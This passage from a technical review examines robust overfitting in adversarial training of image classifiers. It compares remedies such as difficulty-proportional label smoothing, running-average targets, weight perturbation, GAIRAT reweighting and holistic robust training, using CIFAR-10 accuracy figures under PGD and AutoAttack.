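Other accounts focus on which patterns a network learns rather than which examples it learns them from. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) describes adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the trainer, and argues that lowering the learning rate gives the trainer too much of an advantage. The network can then draw more complicated boundaries around individual training images and memorise non-robust features (patterns that predict the label but can be changed by an attacker). After the learning rate dropped, the network correctly classified most of the attacked training images generated before the drop, but what it had memorised didn't help it classify attacked test images.

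This account explains why the decline often starts just after epoch 100. But robust overfitting doesn't require a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues also found it when they lowered the rate smoothly, and *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* found it with a constant rate. The learning rate can therefore affect when and how quickly a network starts to overfit, but reducing it can't be the only cause.

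Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the network's score for "truck" on images of cars, and a one-hot label penalises any probability given to "truck". Early in training, wheels reduce the loss because they rule out most of the wrong classes. Later, the network can reduce the loss further by relying on features that only cars have, even if these are less reliable under attack.

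To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to each class's score on attacked test images, and how much these contributions overlapped between classes. The overlap increased until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, then fell considerably by the end of training. It fell more at larger attack budgets. When they trained with softer labels from another network, both the overlap and robust accuracy fell much less.

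This evidence is mostly correlational. Robust accuracy and feature sharing fell together, but either could have caused the other, or fitting the training data closely could have caused both. Experiments with softer labels don't distinguish between these explanations, because softer labels also make memorisation harder. Hard examples could still play a role under this account. For example, a car that looks much like a truck is a hard image, and giving it a one-hot label pushes the network especially hard to stop relying on wheels.

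## Which changes to adversarial training reduce the damage?

Early stopping already avoids nearly all of the late decline in robust accuracy. Another remedy is worth the extra effort only if it also raises robust accuracy at the best epoch and the gain holds up against strong attacks.

### Softening the labels of hard images

Ordinary label smoothing lowers the probability of the recorded class by the same amount for every image. Lee and colleagues propose difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS), which lowers it most for the hardest images:

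1. Train adversarially for 90 epochs and record how often the network misclassifies each unperturbed training image.
2. Rescale these error rates to a difficulty $s_i$ that runs from 0 for the easiest image to 1 for the hardest.
3. Continue training with a probability of $1-(1-\lambda)s_i$ for the recorded class, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.

With $\lambda=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the easiest image keeps its one-hot label, while the hardest image's label gives 50 percent to its recorded class and 5.6 percent to each of the other nine. The recorded class gets about 90 percent on average, so Lee and colleagues compared DPLS with uniform smoothing that gives every recorded class 90 percent. They also tried removing the hardest tenth of the images. They measured robust accuracy with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack similar to AutoAttack, and reported one figure per method,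 probably from its best epoch.

| Change after epoch 90 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% | 54.08% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% | 52.56% | 54.64% |
| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% | 54.02% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% | 55.19% |

Uniform smoothing had almost no effect, so the choice of which images get softer labels matters. DPLS also raised robust accuracy by 2.1 points at a budget of 4 brightness levels and by 1.5 points at a budget of 2. Robust overfitting is weak or absent at small budgets, so DPLS must do more than prevent it.

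Softer labels did not hurt the harder classes in this case, although they might in others, just as trimming can hurt a poorly fitted minority. DPLS raised robust accuracy from 36.0 to 39.4 percent on the five CIFAR-10 classes with the most hard images, and from 67.6 to 68.7 percent on the other five. With TRADES, the gain on the hard classes was only 0.6 points.

Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that the best label probability is proportional to how strongly an image shows a robust feature. But the quantity they minimise is linear in the label probabilities, each of which can range from 0.5 to 1 in their two-class model. A linear function reaches its minimum at the ends of such a range, so the optimum makes each label either one-hot or completely uninformative, which amounts to removing the hard images. The evidence for gradual softening therefore comes from the experiments, where the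 exact settings mattered little. Robust accuracy stayed between 53.2 and 54.3 percent for values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.7, and a difficulty score from only the first 10 epochs still gave 53.3 percent.

### Using earlier predictions as targets

A network's own predictions can also show which labels to soften. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues keep a running average $p_i$ of the predicted probabilities $f(x_i)$ for each clean image, and penalise predictions on the perturbed image $x_i'$ that depart from it:

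$$p_i\leftarrow 0.9\,p_i+0.1\,f(x_i),\qquad \text{loss}_i=\ell(f(x_i'),y_i)+w\,\|f(x_i')-\hat p_i\|^2.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is $p_i$ rescaled to sum to one, and the weight $w$ rises to 30 during training. Suppose there are two classes and the running average gives the recorded class a probability of 0.4. At full weight, the loss is lowest when the network gives that class a probability of about 0.42, so its prediction can move only slowly towards the one-hot label. If the average is 0.95, the penalty hardly conflicts with the label. Hard images therefore keep soft targets without anyone having to identify them.

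Self-adaptive training, from 2020, uses a running average as the training label itself. Chen and colleagues' method from 2021 combines distillation, which trains one network on the predictions of another, with stochastic weight averaging. It uses two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained in the ordinary way. The weight averaging combines snapshots of the parameters from different points in training. After $k$ snapshots, the average changes with each new one as follows:

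$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\frac{k\,\bar\theta+\theta}{k+1}.$$

Dong, Xu and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Uniform label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21% | 49.73% |
| Distillation and weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Running-average penalty | 50.59% | 49.62% |

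The last three methods beat the best epoch of standard training by 2.5 to 2.9 points, so they improve on early stopping alone. Their results are too close to rank. When Lee and colleagues tested the same three with a larger network and Adaptive Auto Attack, they gained 1.0 to 1.7 points and DPLS gained 2.2. In each comparison, the researchers' own method came first.

Dong, Xu and colleagues found that the penalty raised last-epoch accuracy under AutoAttack on SVHN from 38.2 to 50.6 percent. On the same dataset, it came too late to help Hameed and Buesser's network. The two teams probably used different training schedules.

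In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang choose the softness of the targets automatically. They first train one network adversarially and then use its predictions to train a second. If the first network's scores for an attacked image are $z$, the target is

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{one-hot label}.$$

The temperature $T$ flattens the prediction, and $\lambda$ is now the weight on the prediction. They choose both by minimising the cross-entropy on attacked validation images, where memorising the training labels does not lower the loss. The first network must not have memorised those labels, because its predictions on the training images would then be almost one-hot.

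They compared this with distillation at the fixed settings Chen and colleagues suggested, $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last epochs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.35%, 41.42% | 24.79%, 19.75% | 17.20%, 15.40% |
| Fixed settings | 48.76%, 46.33% | 25.77%, 23.58% | 17.86%, 17.18% |
| Automatic settings | 49.05%, 48.80% | 26.36%, 26.24% | 18.29%, 18.39% |

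The automatic settings on CIFAR-10 were $T=1.47$ and $\lambda=0.8$. If there were two classes and the first network gave the recorded class a probability of 0.3, its target would be 0.49 with these settings and 0.70 with the fixed ones. The fixed settings give the one-hot label half the weight in the target, which may be why they prevented less of the decline.

The method's two theorems state that some value of $T$, and then some value of $\lambda$, brings the target at least as close to the true label probabilities as the unadjusted prediction is. As stated, both hold trivially, because $T=1$ and $\lambda=1$ change nothing.

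Distillation alone also doesn't seem to explain the success of Chen and colleagues' full method. With their settings, distillation alone reached 46.3 percent at the last epoch, while the full method reached 49.8 percent in the other study, from a nearly identical baseline. Weight averaging and the second teacher probably account for much of the difference.

### Raising small losses

Yu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to small losses, so both versions of their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), act on images the model already fits well. On CIFAR-10, these are the images whose loss under attack is below 1.5.

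The first, loss scaling, multiplies each small loss $\ell_i$ by $1.5/\ell_i$ and holds that factor fixed when computing the gradient. For an image with a loss of 0.1, the gradient with respect to the score of its recorded class normally has size 0.095. The factor of 15 raises this to 1.43, while the gradient for even the worst-fitted image has size at most 1. Loss scaling therefore gives hard images less influence relative to easy ones. Yu and colleagues argue that the resulting large steps keep the network from fitting the easy images closely.

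The second version perturbs the parameters:

1. Find the images in the batch with small losses and compute the gradient $g$ of their total loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$.
2. Set $v=\gamma\,\|\theta\|\,g/\|g\|$, a step of fixed relative size $\gamma$ that raises those losses.
3. Train on the small-loss images with the parameters at $\theta+v$, and on the others as usual.

A close fit that depends on exact parameter values disappears at $\theta+v$, so training has to find parameters that still work after a small change. On CIFAR-10, the two versions looked similar under 20-step PGD but completely different under AutoAttack.

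| Training | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| Loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |

Loss scaling nearly eliminated robust overfitting by making the network much less robust throughout training. A small gap between the best and last epochs is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the low robustness and say they designed this version only to investigate the cause of robust overfitting.

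Weight perturbation improves on standard training, and Hameed and Buesser confirmed this in five independent runs per method. At the end of standard training, more than 40 percent of the training images had losses below 0.5, compared with about 20 percent with weight perturbation. On CIFAR-100, weight perturbation gave 27.1 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the best epoch and 26.5 percent at the last, compared with 25.1 and 20.0 percent for standard training.

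These remedies can lower clean accuracy. At the last epoch on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 84.4 percent with standard training, 82.7 with the running-average penalty, 81.8 with weight perturbation and 80.7 with both. Hameed and Buesser recovered most of the loss by also training on a weaker version of each attacked image, taken when the attack first changes the prediction. Adding these images to both remedies raised clean accuracy to 83.8 percent and left accuracy under AutoAttack about the same, at 50.3 percent.

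### More weight near the decision boundary

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced a method called GAIRAT, which gives hard images more weight. The reasoning is that a network has limited capacity and should spend it on images that an attacker can easily push across the decision boundary. GAIRAT counts the PGD steps $\kappa_i$ needed to make the network misclassify image $i$, and minimises

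$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\omega(\kappa_i)\,\ell(\theta;x_i',y_i),$$

where $\omega$ never increases with $\kappa_i$ and the weights average 1. All weights are equal in the first part of training, while the boundary is still unreliable. Mislabeled images need few or no steps, as Zhu and colleagues found, so they get the largest weights, as they do in DRO.

GAIRAT's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.8 percent under PGD with 20 steps, seven points above standard adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed the attack only by multiplying the network's scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities. This leaves the predicted class the same but changes the gradient that the attack follows. GAIRAT's accuracy fell to 43.9 percent, while that of standard adversarial training rose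 from 46.7 to 52.6 percent.

Scaling up a network's scores can help an attacker. Suppose that, among ten classes, the correct one has a score of 1, the runner-up 0.8, and the other eight 0. The runner-up has only 22 percent of the probability on the wrong classes, so the attack is directed mostly at classes whose scores are far below the correct one's. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the runner-up's share to 99.7 percent. But if a network's scores are already far apart, the same multiplication can push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient nearly vanishes, which weakens the attack.

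An attacker can choose whichever version works better, so the relevant figure is each network's lowest accuracy. Across the attacks that Hitaj and colleagues list, that is 46.1 percent for standard training and 43.3 percent for GAIRAT. A GAIRAT network trained with additional images scored 59 percent under AutoAttack, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the images. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method doesn't perform equally well against all attacks. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that GAIRAT and MAIL, another reweighting method, tend to lose accuracy as the scaling factor grows.

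The next table shows the difference in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, between each method and standard adversarial training in the same study. It includes two more reweighting methods that Lee and colleagues tested. MART, from 2019, emphasises misclassified images, and the second method reduces each image's weight in proportion to its difficulty. The stronger attack is AutoAttack, Adaptive Auto Attack or, for GAIRAT, the most damaging of Hitaj and colleagues' attacks.

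| Method | Treatment of hard images | Gain under PGD | Gain under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | More weight | +7.0 | −2.8 |
| MART | More weight | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | Less weight than easy images | +4.6 | −19.9 |
| Difficulty-based weights | Less weight | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| DPLS | Softer labels | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Running-average penalty | Softer targets | +3.2 | +2.9 |
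| MLCAT, weight perturbation | Same weight | +6.2 | +2.7 |

The re-evaluations remove the main evidence that upweighting hard images makes a network more robust. They don't prove that upweighting is always harmful, because loss scaling, which favours easy images, failed even more badly. Large changes to the image weights seem risky in either direction. The methods that soften labels kept nearly all their gains, and mild downweighting of hard images also helped slightly.

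Adversarial training can also use a weaker attack for some images. Friendly adversarial training, from 2020, picks the perturbed image with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by a set margin. An image near the decision boundary then gets a mild perturbation, while one far away may need the full budget. In the figures that Hitaj and colleagues reproduce, clean accuracy was 88.2 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for standard adversarial training, and robust accuracy under PGD was almost identical, at 46.8 and 46.7 percent.

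### Perturbation, sampling error and corruption in one objective

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, return to DRO. They argue that adversarial training guards against perturbed inputs but ignores a second problem, that a finite training sample differs from the distribution behind it. Their holistic robust objective covers both of these and corrupted training data:

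$$\min_\theta\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{LP}_r(\hat P_n,P')\le\epsilon,\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\|Q)\le\rho\quad\text{for some }P'.$$

$\mathrm{LP}_r(\hat P_n,P')$ is the smallest fraction of the data that must move by more than $r$ to turn $\hat P_n$ into $P'$. The adversary can therefore perturb every example by up to $r$, replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of them, and then reweight the result within a KL budget $\rho$. With $\epsilon=\rho=0$, the objective reduces to standard adversarial training.

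For each batch, the algorithm perturbs the images with PGD, solves a small convex problem for the worst-case weights, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This adds less than 6 percent to the training time.

Suppose that an adversary corrupts less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data and that test-time perturbations stay strictly within the budget. Bennouna and colleagues prove that the objective is then at least as high as the test loss, for all parameter values at once, with probability at least

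$$1-e^{-\rho n+O(1)}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which is unusual and useful for large networks. However, the constant hidden in $O(1)$ depends on the size of the space of possible images and labels. That space is enormous for realistic images, so the guarantee may be uninformative at ordinary sample sizes. Bennouna and colleagues also tested the guarantee empirically and report that the training objective exceeded the adversarial test loss.

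A guaranteed upper bound on the loss doesn't stop the model from learning errors. With $\epsilon=0$, the worst-case weights have the form $n w_i=\gamma/(\eta-\ell_i)$, so examples with higher losses still get more weight. In the 100-example case, $\rho=0.1$ raises the mislabeled examples' share from 2 to 15 percent, but the minority's share only from 8.0 to 8.2 percent. The allowance for corruption also moves weight upwards, from the lowest losses to the highest possible loss, which the algorithm approximates by the worst example in the batch. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0$, the mislabeled examples' share would double to 4 percent. DORO, by contrast, uses its allowance to drop the highest losses.

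When Bennouna and colleagues flipped 5 to 25 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels, a positive $\epsilon$ still lowered the test loss. A pessimistic objective reduces the network's confidence, which can lower the cross-entropy even if the predicted classes stay the same, so the lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the network made better decisions.

One explanation of robust overfitting splits the gap between training and test loss in adversarial training into two parts. The first is the gap that ERM would have on data the adversary has already perturbed, and the second comes from the adversary's response to the model. Take two independent training samples and fit a model to each. On the second sample, perturbations chosen against the first model damage it at least as much as perturbations chosen against the second model would. The second part of the gap is this difference in damage, so it is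 never negative, and the total gap is at least as large as the first part.

This proof requires the model and its adversary to be in equilibrium, which holds for convex losses but not necessarily for neural networks. It compares adversarial training with ERM on perturbed data, so it doesn't show that adversarial training overfits more than ERM on clean data. The proof also applies to fully fitted models and doesn't explain why robust accuracy peaks and then falls during training.

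The experiments test the idea more directly. With $\epsilon=0$ and a positive $\rho$, Bennouna and colleagues repeated Rice and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.8% | 53.9% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| Holistic robust training | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Standard, early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |

The reweighting removed most of the decline, but its final error was 2.7 points higher than with early stopping. Bennouna and colleagues argue that test error changes quickly around the best epoch, so early stopping may be unreliable on smaller datasets. The evaluation used the PGD attack, which had made other reweighting methods look more robust than they were.

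This objective gives high losses more weight, yet the decline still shrank, which also complicates the view that hard images cause robust overfitting. Lower confidence could again be the reason, because the reweighting may keep the network from fitting one-hot labels too closely, even though it trains more on the images that those labels suit least.

### With weight averaging and synthetic images

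Weight averaging combines well with softer labels. In Lee and colleagues' 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, adding weight averaging to DPLS raised robust accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack from 53.98 to 55.91 percent. Distillation with weight averaging gave 53.49 percent. The comparison has no run with weight averaging alone, so it doesn't show how much DPLS adds to averaging.

More training data might make these remedies less necessary, because a network can learn patterns from many similar images instead of memorising a few hard ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding a million images generated by a diffusion model to CIFAR-10's 50,000. They used robust self-training, in which a classifier labels the added images. DPLS raised robust accuracy from 57.26 to 57.81 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 84.82 to 84.43 percent. The 0.55-point gain in robust accuracy is half of what DPLS added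 to TRADES without the synthetic images, and is small enough that it might be due to the choice of random seed.

This test didn't include weight averaging, so it is an open question whether softer labels still help when training combines early stopping, weight averaging and a large synthetic dataset. Softening only the labels of the synthetic images gave 57.62 percent, and softening only those of the original images gave 57.35 percent. If the difference is real, most of the remaining benefit comes from the synthetic images, whose labels no person has checked.
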